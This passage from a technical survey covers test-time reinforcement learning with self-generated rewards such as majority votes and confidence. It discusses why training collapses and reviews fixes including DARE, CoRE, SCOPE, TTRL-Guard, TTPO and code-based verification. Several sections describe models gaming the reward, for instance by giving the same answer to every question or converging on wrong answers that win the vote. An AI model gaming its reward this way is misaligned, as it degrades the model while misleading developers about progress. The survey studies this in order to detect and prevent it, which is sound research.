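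They also took the vote only once, with the original model, and kept those pseudo-labels throughout training. This made training much more stable and gave about the same accuracy as fresh votes. With fixed labels, a model can no longer get a high reward by answering 1 to everything, because it is rewarded only where the stored label is 1.

The third remedy was to train only on the easiest third of DAPO. The researchers selected these problems either by the original model's accuracy, which requires true answers, or by the share of its answers that matched its most common one, which can be measured without them. Both versions avoided collapse over three passes and performed about as well as training on all of DAPO with true answers. The average reward quickly reached about 0.9, which left little to learn from. The researchers warn that longer training could still cause a collapse.

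### Rise and fall across five rewards

He et al. tested whether better settings could prevent collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with majority votes and four confidence rewards, and varied the temperature, mini-batch size, number of rollouts and KL penalty for each.

With majority-vote rewards, accuracy at first matched or exceeded what training on true answers achieved. The reward then kept rising while reward accuracy and test accuracy fell. Accuracy eventually declined under nearly all the settings, which mainly affected when the decline began. For example, a temperature of 1.2 delayed collapse for the entropy, log-probability and sequence-probability rewards. When the researchers combined the most helpful settings and trained for longer, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes over the data.

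The later decline probably occurs because questions with clear majorities are the first to become unanimous and drop out of training. The remaining updates then come increasingly from contested questions, where the vote is less reliable. This would also explain why easier questions delay the decline.

He et al. conclude that collapse is inevitable, but their results for self-certainty do not fully support this. Training with this reward kept accuracy steady at every number of rollouts they tried and did not collapse with a KL penalty, although it also improved the model very little. Most of the tuning runs lasted only one pass through the data, or about 270 steps, so it is unknown whether the stable ones would have collapsed later.

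### Why a small set of questions can be safer

The same researchers then trained the model on random subsets of DAPO, using majority-vote rewards. Every run lasted 600 steps with 32 questions per step, so the model saw each question in the smaller subsets far more often.

| Questions | Passes in 600 steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 38 | Collapse |
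| 2,048 | 9 | Collapse |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | Collapse |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | Collapse |

In the smaller experiments, which were repeated with three random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 questions and always collapsed with 512. Repetition is therefore not the cause, since the model trained on each question most often in the stable runs.

He et al. attribute the difference to how far training moves the model from its starting point. Training on a few questions requires only small, local changes to the weights, while training on many requires broader changes that also affect other questions. As evidence, they report that the KL divergence from the original model was larger with 512 questions than with 32.

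This measurement supports the researchers' explanation only indirectly. They calculated the divergence on the training questions, but the explanation concerns changes elsewhere. A collapsed model also gives very different responses from the original, so the larger divergence may be a result of the collapse and not its cause. The published values are probably averages per token, since the value for 32 questions is only 0.057. If a model goes from giving an answer 40% of the time to always giving it, the divergence over whole responses is at least $\log(1/0.4)$, or 0.92.

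Shafayat and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. When they adapted their model to the 30 problems of AIME 2024, its rollouts soon agreed on the answer to nearly every problem. Further updates then had almost no effect, and accuracy stayed high. A large training set keeps supplying questions on which the rollouts disagree, so training keeps pushing the model towards agreement. The two explanations are compatible, because a model whose updates have almost no effect also stays close to where it started.

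He and colleagues also trained on 40 AMC problems and saw both the reward and the true accuracy rise and then level off. They describe adaptation to small test sets as a safe use of self-generated rewards.

### Collapses on small test sets

The results from Wang and colleagues in their study of majority-vote reliability do not fit that conclusion. The table counts the collapses among their five models on each test set:

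| Test set | Questions | Passes | Collapses with TTRL | Collapses with RENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 240 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 240 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| AMC | 83 | 80 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| GPQA | 198 | 40 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 40 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| MMLU-Pro mathematics | 1,351 | 80 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Nine of the 14 collapses happened on the three smallest test sets, each with fewer than 128 questions, so a small test set alone does not make adaptation safe.

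The type of reward probably explains much of the difference. Seven of those nine collapses came from RENT, whereas the experiments on dataset size used only majority votes. A majority-vote reward stops updating the model once all the rollouts agree, but RENT's entropy reward can keep updating it long after its answers have stopped changing.

The two TTRL collapses on small sets involved models that got almost every problem wrong before training. On AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct started at 0.8% and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at 0.3%. Nearly all the Qwen model's pseudo-labels were wrong throughout training, so it could score zero by settling on one wrong answer to each problem, without losing its general ability. He and colleagues also looked for damage on other benchmarks, so a run they consider safe could still reinforce wrong answers to the questions it trained on.

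Neither the learning rate nor the number of passes explains the collapse well on its own. Wang and colleagues used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, half that of the stable runs on small sets, and made 240 passes over AIME, compared with 600 over the set of 32 questions. Their mini-batches may have mattered more. They list batches of 24 questions for AIME and mini-batches of four, which would mean six updates from one set of votes. Reusing old votes this way hastened collapse in the tuning experiments on DAPO. But Lin and colleagues list mini-batches of one question from batches of eight, and TTRL still improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all four of their benchmarks.

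Question difficulty also seems to matter. The MATH-500 runs had nearly the same schedule as the runs on 512 DAPO questions, with 32 questions per step and about 40 passes. TTRL did not collapse on MATH-500 with any of the five models, but the model trained on DAPO collapsed with all three seeds. MATH-500 is easier, although the models and the learning rate also differed.

The multiple-choice format may have contributed to the collapse on MMLU-Pro mathematics, where questions have up to ten options. A model can reach full agreement by always choosing the same letter, which would explain why Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct ended near chance level with TTRL. But no TTRL run collapsed on GPQA, which is also multiple-choice, with four options per question. The MMLU-Pro runs processed about 3,400 batches, compared with about 500 on GPQA, so the collapse may have come from the combination of multiple-choice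 answers and long training.

These studies differ in several ways, so comparing them cannot isolate a single cause. Most plausibly, a small test set protects a model from collapse when enough of the model's first votes are right and the reward stops changing the model once its rollouts agree.

### The flip rate and the loss of correct answers

Lin and colleagues looked for a warning signal in the votes themselves. Their flip rate is the share of questions whose majority answer changed from one step to the next. They also calculate it for each question over its last $W$ votes:

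$$\text{FR}_i^t = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{s=t-W+1}^{t}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat a_i^{\,s} \ne \hat a_i^{\,s-1}\big]$$

Here $\hat a_i^{\,s}$ is the pseudo-label for question $i$ at step $s$, and $W$ is 5. If six successive votes give 204, 113, 204, 204, 113 and 113, the answer changes three times in five steps, so the flip rate is 0.6.

During TTRL, the flip rate typically rises early, while the model still gives varied answers to each question, and falls as it settles on one. In the runs that go wrong, accuracy doesn't visibly drop until then. The researchers call the early period the "Correct-Answer Extinction Window" because a correct answer can still win votes during it but seldom recovers afterwards.

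Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ended up getting some MATH-500 problems wrong or answering them much less accurately. At first, the correct answer won the vote on these problems about 58% of the time. By the last third of training, it almost never won. The correct answer appeared in 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and in 3.3% after the flip rate had fallen.

The loss is hard to reverse because a correct minority answer earns no reward. Each time it appears in a group with a different majority, the update makes it less likely. Once its probability falls to 1%, a group of 64 rollouts has a 53% chance of not containing it. At 0.1%, the chance is 94%.

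Part of this decline occurs because the researchers selected problems with bad outcomes, so correct answers had to be rare by the end. The timing is more informative. The window lasted for about the first third of training on MATH-500 and closed sooner on AIME, so intervening later would miss most of the chance to save correct answers. TTRL-Guard, the researchers' modified version of TTRL, uses the flip rate to intervene during this window.

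However, a falling flip rate shows when a model is settling on its answers, but not whether they are right. The rate also falls when the model settles on a correct answer, which is how TTRL is supposed to work.

### The model collapse step

He et al. compare models by their model collapse step, the point at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. This is an extreme condition because a wrong answer that loses the vote is correctly given a reward of 0, so reward accuracy can approach zero only if nearly all rollouts agree on wrong answers.

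Researchers trained seven OLMo, Llama and Qwen models on DAPO with majority-vote rewards. They used mini-batches of one question to make collapse happen sooner. The models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. Models that lasted longer generally gained more on AIME 2024 from one pass of ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers.

The collapse step predicted these gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did. Pass@256 is the share of questions with at least one correct answer among 256 samples. The difference can be misleading on multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses often enough will eventually choose the right option.

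Seven models are too few to establish how precise the ranking is. They also fall into two groups, with three collapsing by step 22 and four lasting beyond step 110, so much of the correlation may come from the gap between the groups. The claimed 5.6-fold reduction in tokens may also be too high, because it assumes 32 questions per step. The default was 64, which would make the reduction 2.8-fold.

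The test helps a developer choose a model for later training with true answers. The test itself also needs true answers, so it is less useful for deciding when to stop adapting a model to a new test set.

### Three regimes for exploration

*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) examines how much exploration a model needs to avoid committing to one answer. The paper uses "exploration" to mean any term in the reward or loss that keeps probability spread over many answers, and "collapse" to mean that one answer takes over on a single question, even if that answer is correct.

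Their theory treats one question as a choice among $n$ answers and replaces the random updates with their average effect. In the simplest case, the reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and an exploration term of strength $c$ pulls the probabilities towards equality. Two boundaries then separate three regimes:

$$c_{\text{lower}} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad c_{\text{upper}} = \frac{n}{4(n-1)}$$

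With ten possible answers, the boundaries are 0.10 and about 0.28.

| Exploration strength | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | The model commits to whichever answer was most likely at the start |
| Between 0.10 and 0.28 | The starting probabilities decide whether it commits or stays spread out |
| Above 0.28 | The answers become equally likely, even if the model had already committed to one |

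In the middle regime, acting early requires less exploration. If one answer leads with probability $M < 1/2$ and the others are equally likely, the model avoids committing when

$$c > \frac{n}{n-1}M(1-M)$$

For ten answers, this threshold is 0.18 when the leading answer has 20% of the probability and 0.27 when it has 40%. At $c = 0.2$, a leading answer that starts below about 24% loses its advantage, while one that starts above that grows to about 76%.

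The boundaries depend on the reward. They rise to 0.363 and 0.766 for TTRL's majority vote with ten answers and 16 rollouts, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In both cases, if the loss includes the exploration term, the learning rate affects how quickly the model commits but not whether it does. Raising the sampling temperature also changes only the speed. This fits the tuning experiments on DAPO, in which most settings only delayed the decline.

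GRPO also divides the reward by its standard deviation, but leaves the KL penalty undivided. As the answers become more uniform, the standard deviation shrinks and the reward becomes stronger relative to the penalty. This may help explain why weak KL penalties do so little to prevent collapse. Hwang and Hwang calculate that a bonus for rare answers must be stronger than $1/\log(G-1)$ for groups of $G$ rollouts, or about 0.29 for 32 rollouts. The bonus needs to be two to three times stronger if the algorithm adds it after the division.

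Exploration that treats all answers alike can keep a correct minority answer among the samples, but it doesn't change which answer is most common. Adding a bonus for rare answers to TTRL preserved more correct answers and raised pass@32 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500. Pass@1 was lower than with ordinary TTRL because the model gave its most common answers less consistently. The bonus is useful mainly if something else can later select the right answer.

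The theory models each question separately, so it does not cover a model that learns to answer "1" to every question. It also leaves out chance, which can decide between two answers that are nearly tied.

### Knowing when to stop

Stopping at the right moment can keep the early gains and avoid the collapse, but without true answers, a developer can't tell which checkpoint is best. The reward rises and the flip rate falls in both good and bad runs. Entropy is no more reliable, because although it fell in the experiments with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a collapsed model can also produce almost random, high-entropy text before a fixed answer.

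Stopping training after a fixed number of steps does not solve the problem either. In one experiment on DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, while a Llama base model collapsed by step 40 on the same data.

Some collapses are easy to notice without labels, such as when a model starts giving the same number to many unrelated questions. A developer could also return to an earlier checkpoint after a sudden jump in KL divergence, like the one Shafayat and colleagues observed. Neither check would catch a model that gradually settles on a different, plausible wrong answer to each question.

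A small labelled validation set is more reliable, as long as its questions resemble those the model has to answer. The peaks that coincided in the DAPO experiment were all on competition mathematics, so they do not show that a mathematics set could identify when to stop training for chemistry. With only 174 questions and one answer to each, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.8 points, which is small enough to reveal a collapse but too large to choose reliably between two checkpoints that differ by a point or two.

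## Ways to make the self-generated reward more reliable

Stopping early limits the damage from wrong votes, but it doesn't make the votes more accurate. Researchers have also tried to improve the reward by using details of the rollouts that a plain vote count ignores, the model's answers to other questions, or the strength and history of each vote. All of this information comes from the model, but a few methods add outside evidence, such as the output of a program.

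### One question under three rewards

Suppose a model produces ten rollouts for a problem whose correct answer is 204. Five end with the answer 113, four with 204 and one with 87. A majority vote picks 113, so TTRL rewards the five rollouts with that wrong answer and gives the four correct ones no more reward than the one with 87.

A distribution-based reward, such as EMPO's, gives each rollout the share of the votes that its answer received. A rollout that answers 204 then gets 0.4, not far below the 0.5 for one that answers 113.

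A minority-preserving reward keeps the vote but adds a small reward, ε, for losing answers with enough support. TTRL-Guard, Lin and colleagues' modified version of TTRL, sets the threshold at a quarter of the rollouts, rounded down, which is two votes here. It calculates a separate loss from these small rewards and gives that loss up to 30% of the total weight.

The table shows each rollout's reward, with its advantage in brackets. The last column assumes the full 30% and GRPO's usual normalisation for both losses, so the size of ε cancels out.

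| Answer | Votes | Plain vote | Share of votes | Minority-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 (wrong) | 5 | 1 (+1.00) | 0.5 (+0.69) | 1 (+0.46) |
| 204 (correct) | 4 | 0 (−1.00) | 0.4 (−0.17) | ε (−0.33) |
| 87 (wrong) | 1 | 0 (−1.00) | 0.1 (−2.74) | 0 (−0.94) |

Both alternatives reduce the penalty on the correct answer, 204, which gives it more time to win a later vote. But its advantage stays negative, and 113 still gains probability. Reversing this requires a signal other than the vote count that favors 204.

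### Confidence and similarity among the rollouts

Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, use the model's confidence as that reason. Their method, DARE, adjusts each answer's share of the votes:

$$\hat p(a) = \frac{n(a)/u(a)}{\sum_{a'} n(a')/u(a')}$$

Here $n(a)$ is the number of rollouts that end in answer $a$, and $u(a)$ is the average entropy of their tokens. In the example, 204 overtakes 113 if its average entropy is more than 20% lower than 113's. If it is 30% lower and the other two answers have equal entropy, the advantages become +0.62 for 204 and +0.09 for 113.

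DARE then adds a bonus for answers that are both rare and confident:

$$b(a) = \alpha\left(1-\frac{n(a)}{M}\right)\big(1-u(a)\big)$$

$M$ is the number of rollouts and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Because the rarest answers can get the largest bonus, DARE also drops any answer whose adjusted share falls below a threshold. If all the answers are equally uncertain, the bonus can never lift a rarer answer above a more common one. DARE therefore depends on correct rollouts being more confident than wrong ones. It makes the reward less reliable on questions with a tempting wrong answer.

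With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DARE reached 19.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8% for TTRL. Most of this advantage came from adding the bonus and the threshold, since the distribution-based reward alone reached 16.6%, 0.8 points above TTRL. Du and colleagues credit most of the gain to the distribution-based reward, which is true only of the gain over the untrained model. On the larger Qwen3-4B, DARE scored slightly below TTRL on the same exam, at 47.8% compared with 48.7%.

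Counting answers ignores the model's confidence and whether rollouts with the same answer follow similar derivations. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) uses both. It treats the rollouts as points in a graph and links those that end in the same answer, with a stronger link if the two texts are similar and the model was confident in both. All rollouts start with equal weight. An iterative procedure then shifts weight towards rollouts with strong links to others until it settles on one group, whose answer becomes the pseudo-label.

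Large groups have a head start because they begin with more of the weight. If a correct group of $n$ rollouts competes with a wrong group of $m$, the correct one wins only if its links are stronger by a factor of more than

$$\frac{m-1}{n-1}$$

In the example this is 4/3, so the links among the four correct rollouts must be at least a third stronger. For eight correct rollouts against 24 wrong ones, the factor is about 3.3. Under the paper's settings, text similarity alone can make one link at most about 1.8 times as strong as another, which isn't enough for the correct answer to win in that case.

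Greater confidence in the correct rollouts can lower the required factor. If their average log-probability per token is higher by $\delta$ than that of the incorrect rollouts, the factor is multiplied by $e^{-\delta/0.25}$, so a difference of 0.31 cuts it from 3.3 to below 1. The factor rises when the model is more confident in the wrong solution. In the earlier question about average speed, where the wrong solution led by 0.08, it would rise by about a third.

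In the update, CoRE also gives higher rewards to winning rollouts with stronger links and reduces the influence of questions whose winning group is loosely connected. Rollouts with any other answer still receive no reward.

Mehrish and Vascon compared CoRE with TTRL in 42 combinations of model and benchmark, with three training runs for each. CoRE raised accuracy by 21.7 points on average and TTRL by 20.4. Much of this difference comes from the 14 combinations that used only problems from one of the two hardest levels of MATH-500, where CoRE led by an average of 2.7 points, compared with 0.6 in the other 28. On the full MATH-500 set, CoRE beat TTRL with only one of the seven models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose score rose from 71.7% to 77.0%.

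### Confidence in each step, and several labels at once

A single confidence average over a long solution can hide one doubtful step among many easy ones. SCOPE, the method in *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025), therefore splits each rollout at its blank lines and calculates confidence for each step before averaging over the steps, so a short step counts as much as a long one. It uses the result to weight each rollout's vote. In the example, 204 would win if the average confidence of its rollouts were more than 25% higher than that of the rollouts for 113.

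SCOPE also divides the rollouts into subgroups and gives each subgroup its own pseudo-label, rather than using one for the whole group. A vote among answers redrawn at random from all the rollouts decides each label. If each vote used ten redrawn answers, 204 would get more votes than 113 about 30% of the time, even without the confidence weights. Some of the correct rollouts would then earn a reward. SCOPE chooses the subgroup size by balancing how often rollouts agree with their labels against how many different labels appear.

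On AIME 2024, SCOPE raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to 22.5%, compared with 16.5% for TTRL. The subgroups mattered more than the confidence weights. Confidence weights alone, with one label for all the rollouts, scored 16.7%, while subgroups alone, with unweighted votes, scored 20.4%. On Qwen3-8B, however, each part alone raised the score only slightly, from TTRL's 47.1% to just under 48%, while the two together raised it to 52.7%.

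All three papers tested the same model on the same three benchmarks, so their baselines give an idea of how much plain TTRL's scores vary between studies. Each cell shows the score with TTRL and then with the new method.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARE | 15.8 → 19.8 | 47.3 → 50.2 | 73.0 → 73.6 |
| CoRE | 20.0 → 18.9 | 47.3 → 48.9 | 71.7 → 77.0 |
| SCOPE | 16.5 → 22.5 | 48.9 → 51.2 | 72.6 → 76.9 |
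| Range of the TTRL scores | 4.2 points | 1.6 points | 1.3 points |

On AIME, DARE's improvement is smaller than the range of the baselines. SCOPE's improvement exceeds that range, but CoRE's three TTRL runs had a standard deviation of 5.5 points, almost as much as SCOPE's gain. On AMC, the improvements from DARE and SCOPE exceed the range by about one problem or less. The clearest improvements are on MATH-500, where CoRE gains 5.3 points and SCOPE gains 4.3.

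Lin and colleagues independently tested SCOPE on four mathematics benchmarks. Its average score was 5.5 points higher than TTRL's with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 1.9 points higher with Qwen3-4B, but 0.3 points lower with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. SCOPE's benefit therefore seems real but depends on the model.

### Other wordings and practice questions

A model may give a wrong answer because of the question's wording, such as an ambiguous phrase or numbers in a misleading order. Asking the same question in different words can reveal such answers. Co-rewarding, a method from 2025, rewards agreement between the model's answers to a question and to a rephrased version of it.

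*Self-Harmony* (2025) uses a similar idea to choose the pseudo-label. The model rewrites the question and answers both versions, and the method combines an answer's two vote shares with the harmonic mean:

$$h(a) = \frac{2\,p_0(a)\,p_1(a)}{p_0(a)+p_1(a)}$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the answer's shares under the original and the new wording. An answer with shares of 50% and 10% scores 0.17, while one with 40% and 20% scores 0.27, although both average 30%. The formula thus favours answers whose shares depend less on the wording.

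Co-rewarding has done poorly as a baseline in other groups' experiments. In Wang and colleagues' study of majority-vote reliability, it beat TTRL in only two of 30 combinations of model and benchmark and did worse in 23. In SCOPE's experiments with Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, Co-rewarding scored 28.4% and TTRL scored 47.1%. TTRL was also a baseline in these experiments, so the gap can't be explained just by researchers tuning their own methods more carefully. Rephrasing a question also adds a new risk, because the model may accidentally change the question's meaning.

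Two methods from 2026 use the test questions to create new training questions. TTVS (test-time variational synthesis) generates variations of the test questions during training, so the model doesn't keep training on a single wording. TTSR uses one model as both teacher and student. As the teacher, the model analyzes its failed attempts and writes new questions that target the weaknesses it finds, then it trains on them as the student.

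Practice questions can help if they are easier than the original, because the majority answer is then more likely to be right and the skill may transfer to the original question. But they have no answer key, so the model must also judge which attempts failed and what the right answers to its new questions are. If the model misunderstands a principle, it can get every practice question it writes about that principle wrong in the same way.

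### Weaker updates when the vote is weak

The methods so far try to find a better label. Another option is to keep a doubtful label but learn less from it. PC-Dr.DPO, which Wang and colleagues developed, does this to reduce the effect of sampling noise in the votes. The method trains on preference pairs and gives pair $i$ a weight of

$$w_i \propto \nu_i^{1/\beta_x}, \qquad \beta_x = 2\kappa$$

Here $\nu_i$ measures how strongly the current model already prefers the winning response, relative to the reference model, and $\kappa$ is the most common answer's share of the rollouts. When the vote is weak (low $\kappa$), weight shifts towards pairs that the model already ranks the same way as the vote. These pairs need less change, so the update is smaller. For example, two pairs with $\nu$ of 0.8 and 0.4 get weights of 60% and 40% if the most common answer has 90% of the votes, but 67% and 33%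 if it has 50%. This shift in weights lowers the paper's upper bound on the size of the update by about 8%.

The effect is even weaker at the start of each round. The reference model is the one that produced the rollouts, so before the first update every $\nu$ is exactly 0.5 and all pairs count equally, however close the vote was. Given this, the link to vote strength seems to matter a surprising amount. Without it, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score fell from 45.8% to 42.0% on AMC, a difference of about three problems, and by one point on MATH-500.

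PC-Dr.DPO also replaces the plain vote with a score based on how much the previous update raised each rollout's probability, and it replays stored answers to questions on which the model's rollouts once all agreed. The full method beat TTRL in 19 of the 30 combinations, tied in six and did worse in five. Its largest gains came from preventing damage. On MMLU-Pro mathematics, TTRL left Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct near chance level, while PC-Dr.DPO raised its score from 39.5% to 45.3%. The two models whose first votes on AIME 2025 were almost all wrong still collapsed, as they had with TTRL.

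### Using the history of the vote

TTRL-Guard also considers how the vote has changed over time, as measured by the flip rate.

If a question's winning answer keeps changing, TTRL-Guard reduces that question's influence by multiplying its loss by 1 minus half the flip rate. A flip rate of 0.6 gives a weight of 0.7, which falls to 0.49 if the leading answer also has more than 60% of the votes. Lin and colleagues first describe this as scaling the reward, but their final objective applies the weight to the loss. Scaling the reward alone would have no effect, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel the weight.

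The minority rewards from the 5-4-1 example apply during the same unstable period. In the experiments, an answer needs eight of 32 votes to qualify for one. A plausible wrong answer can reach that number as easily as the correct one, and Lin and colleagues found that giving the minority loss more than 30% of the weight lowered accuracy.

Later, once a contested question has settled, the program skips its update 70% of the time, but it never skips more than a quarter of the questions in one step. A question has settled when its leading answer has averaged more than half the votes over the last five rounds. Skipping updates slows the reinforcement of both wrong and right answers, since the program can't distinguish between them.

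With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, TTRL-Guard raised the AIME 2025 score from TTRL's 15.6% to 24.1%. Its loss scaling alone reached 23.3%. Another group's TTRL run with this model scored 17.4%, so TTRL-Guard's score is well above both baselines, though the gain amounts to only two or three problems. The model gained one to two points on the other three benchmarks.

The results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500 are harder to interpret. TTRL-Guard reduced the share of problems classed as degraded from 53.8% to 24.0%, and pass@1 rose from 52.1% to 57.3%. The method clearly helped in this group's setup, but its final score was no better than the 57.4% and 61.6% that two other studies had reported for plain TTRL on the same model and benchmark. PC-Dr.DPO's 58.4% also falls within the range of the TTRL baselines.

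TTRL-Guard has about a dozen settings of its own. Lin and colleagues examined the main ones by measuring true accuracy on MATH-500. They warn that other datasets may need different values, but finding those values would require an answer key.

### Treating agreement and disagreement differently

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *TTPO* that when Qwen3-1.7B trained on AIME 2026, about 85% of its majority-vote pseudo-labels were wrong. On the questions with wrong labels, about 79% of the rollouts that disagreed with the label were also wrong. The researchers conclude that penalising disagreement with the majority answer is usually justified, but imitating that answer is riskier.

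Their method therefore updates the model differently for each group. GRPO penalizes rollouts that disagree with the pseudo-label. When a rollout agrees, a second copy of the model receives the pseudo-label as a hint and rescores the rollout token by token. The update then moves the model's token probabilities towards that copy's. This gives the model feedback on every token instead of only one score for the whole rollout.

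The 79% figure is less reassuring than it seems because, when the label is wrong, every rollout that agrees with it is also wrong, so all the correct rollouts are among the remaining 21% of those that disagree. The penalty therefore falls on the more accurate group, and the update still favours the wrong answer, as it does with lucky hits. Wang and colleagues argue that the other half of the method can help even then, because it transfers behaviour from the model's long-reasoning mode to its ordinary mode. If so, some of the benefit does not come from better labels.

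The table shows average accuracy on three recent competitions: AIME 2026, HMMT 2026 and BRUMO 2025.

| Model | Original | TTRL | TTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.0 | 40.2 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.4 | 58.8 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.7 | 63.0 | 65.3 |

AIME 2026 took place after the release of these models, so they can't have memorised its problems in pretraining. On that exam, Qwen3-1.7B improved from 37.8% to 39.2% with TTRL and to 48.9% with TTPO. However, all these scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they may be too high.

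TTPO also selects which tokens to update. Most tokens in a failed solution may be sensible, so it penalises only the half that look most like confident mistakes, meaning low-probability tokens at positions where the model's predictions have low entropy. *SPINE* (2025) instead updates only the positions with the highest entropy, where the reasoning could branch in different directions. It also tries to keep the entropy at these positions within a set range, so that the model doesn't commit to one branch too early or become erratic.

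The two methods thus choose almost opposite tokens, though for different purposes. TTPO's experiments suggest that the choice of tokens matters. In a version trained on a separate set of problems, penalising all tokens in the failed rollouts lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score from 46.5% to 45.4% on AIME 2026 and from 54.7% to 50.0% on BRUMO 2025.

### Mistakes that the model makes every time

Suppose a model always answers 45 km/h to a question about a car's average speed on a round trip, when the correct answer is 40. Its confidence is high at every step, its solutions are all similar, and it gives the same answer when the question is about a train instead. The distribution-based reward is then the same for every rollout, CoRE finds one tightly linked group, and SCOPE assigns the same label to every subgroup. The flip rate is zero, and there are no minority answers to protect. The model's answers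 to rephrased questions agree with the mistake, and it would make the same mistake on practice questions about other trips. Correcting it requires evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own predictions.

### Running code before counting votes

In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) add such evidence to the vote by running code. In their method, T3RL, a verifier language model translates the calculations in each rollout into a short Python program, runs it, and compares the result with the rollout's answer. A rollout whose answer matches counts as $\omega$ votes, and any other rollout counts as one. T3RL then takes the vote and assigns rewards exactly as in TTRL.

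In the 5-4-1 example, suppose that only one rollout passes the check, and it is one of the four correct ones. The answer 204 then has $3 + \omega$ votes against five for 113, so it wins if $\omega$ is greater than 2. If it wins, all four correct rollouts earn the reward, including the three that didn't pass the check.

With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Liao and colleagues compare T3RL's scores with those of the original TTRL: 20.8% versus 15.8% on AIME 2024, 50.9% versus 48.9% on AMC, and 74.6% versus 73.0% on MATH-500. Each gain is slightly larger than the range of the TTRL baselines for this model. SCOPE's reported scores are higher on all three benchmarks, and it runs no code, so these results show no clear advantage for tool checks over better use of the votes. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, T3RL scored 63.3% on MATH-500 and the original TTRL scored 61.6%.

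The modest gains may reflect the limits of what the code can check. Python will catch a multiplication error, but the program follows the rollout's reasoning. For the round trip, it could calculate (30 + 60)/2, get 45, and confirm the wrong answer. The arithmetic is external evidence, but a language model still chooses what to calculate, so T3RL's reward is only partly self-generated and can still fail when the model misunderstands the question.

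### When the question supplies its own test

Some tasks allow a check that depends much less on the model. He and colleagues point to problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify, such as the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. The player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 52 from 2, 3, 7 and 25. One solution is 25 + 3 × (7 + 2). A short program can confirm that the expression uses only the given numbers, each at most once, and equals 52.

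Suppose five of eight rollouts propose 25 × 2 + 3 and claim that it makes 52, two give up, and one finds the correct solution. A majority vote on the expressions would reward the five wrong rollouts. The checker would calculate that the expression equals 53 and reward only the correct rollout. It would also accept any other valid solution, whereas a vote would split between different correct expressions. If no rollout solved the puzzle, the model would not update, so it would not reinforce a mistake.

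Here the reward is no longer self-generated, because it comes from checking each attempt against the rules of the puzzle. The model still produces the attempts itself and needs no answer key. He et al. give other examples of such checks. A program can test a proposed integral by evaluating it numerically at several points, and the proof checker Lean can verify a formal proof in seconds.

They consider rewards from a rule-based checker more promising for long training than rewards based on votes or confidence, because the checker stays equally reliable as the model changes. A model that learned to answer 1 to every Countdown puzzle would earn nothing. However, flaws in the checker's rules would make the reward less reliable.

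Some questions also lack a ready-made check. A Countdown puzzle specifies exactly what a valid solution must satisfy, but the round-trip question doesn't. Someone has to turn that question into a program that checks answers, and if the model does this itself, the check can contain the same misunderstanding as its answer.

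## Results on new subjects, languages and kinds of input

Most adaptation experiments use competition mathematics, on which developers had already trained the models heavily. Moving from one contest to another mainly makes the questions harder. A smaller set covers science, medicine and images, but few of these experiments show whether the gains come from adapting to new inputs or from using the answer format better.

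### Harder questions

When Zuo and colleagues adapted Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to each difficulty level of MATH-500 separately, the accuracy gain fell from 45.4 points at level 1 to 16.8 at level 5. The model started at similar accuracy on both levels, so room for improvement does not explain the difference. Adaptation removed 61% to 64% of the errors at levels 1 to 3, 39% at level 4 and 22% at level 5.

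Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TTVS*, repeated the comparison with Qwen3-4B. Their method, which adds reworded versions of the test questions, beat TTRL by 2.3 points at level 1 and by 8.7 at level 5. They suggest that rewording makes up for gaps in the model's knowledge on hard problems, but TTRL had already reached 93.0% at level 1, which left little room for improvement. TTVS removed about a third of TTRL's remaining errors at level 1 and about a fifth at level 5, so by this measure its advantage did not grow with difficulty.

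All five levels come from one well-known collection of problems, whose answers the model may have memorised. Newer contests reduce this risk. Wang and colleagues used TTPO to adapt Qwen3-4B, without labels, to problems from three recent competitions. Its average score reached 61.1%, slightly above the 60.7% of the larger, unadapted Qwen3-8B. Most of these problems were new, but their subject and format were familiar.

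### Adapting on one benchmark and testing on another

If adaptation taught a model about one kind of question, the benefit should shrink on other kinds. In *SPINE*, Wu, George and colleagues (2025) adapted Qwen3-1.7B to one benchmark at a time and scored it on four. They used their own variant of TTRL, which updates only the tokens where the model is least certain.

| Adapted on | AIME 2025 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
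|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 | 25.3 | 71.6 | 9.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 36.7 | 56.6 | 80.6 | 23.9 |
| AMC | 10.0 | 62.7 | 76.6 | 30.0 |
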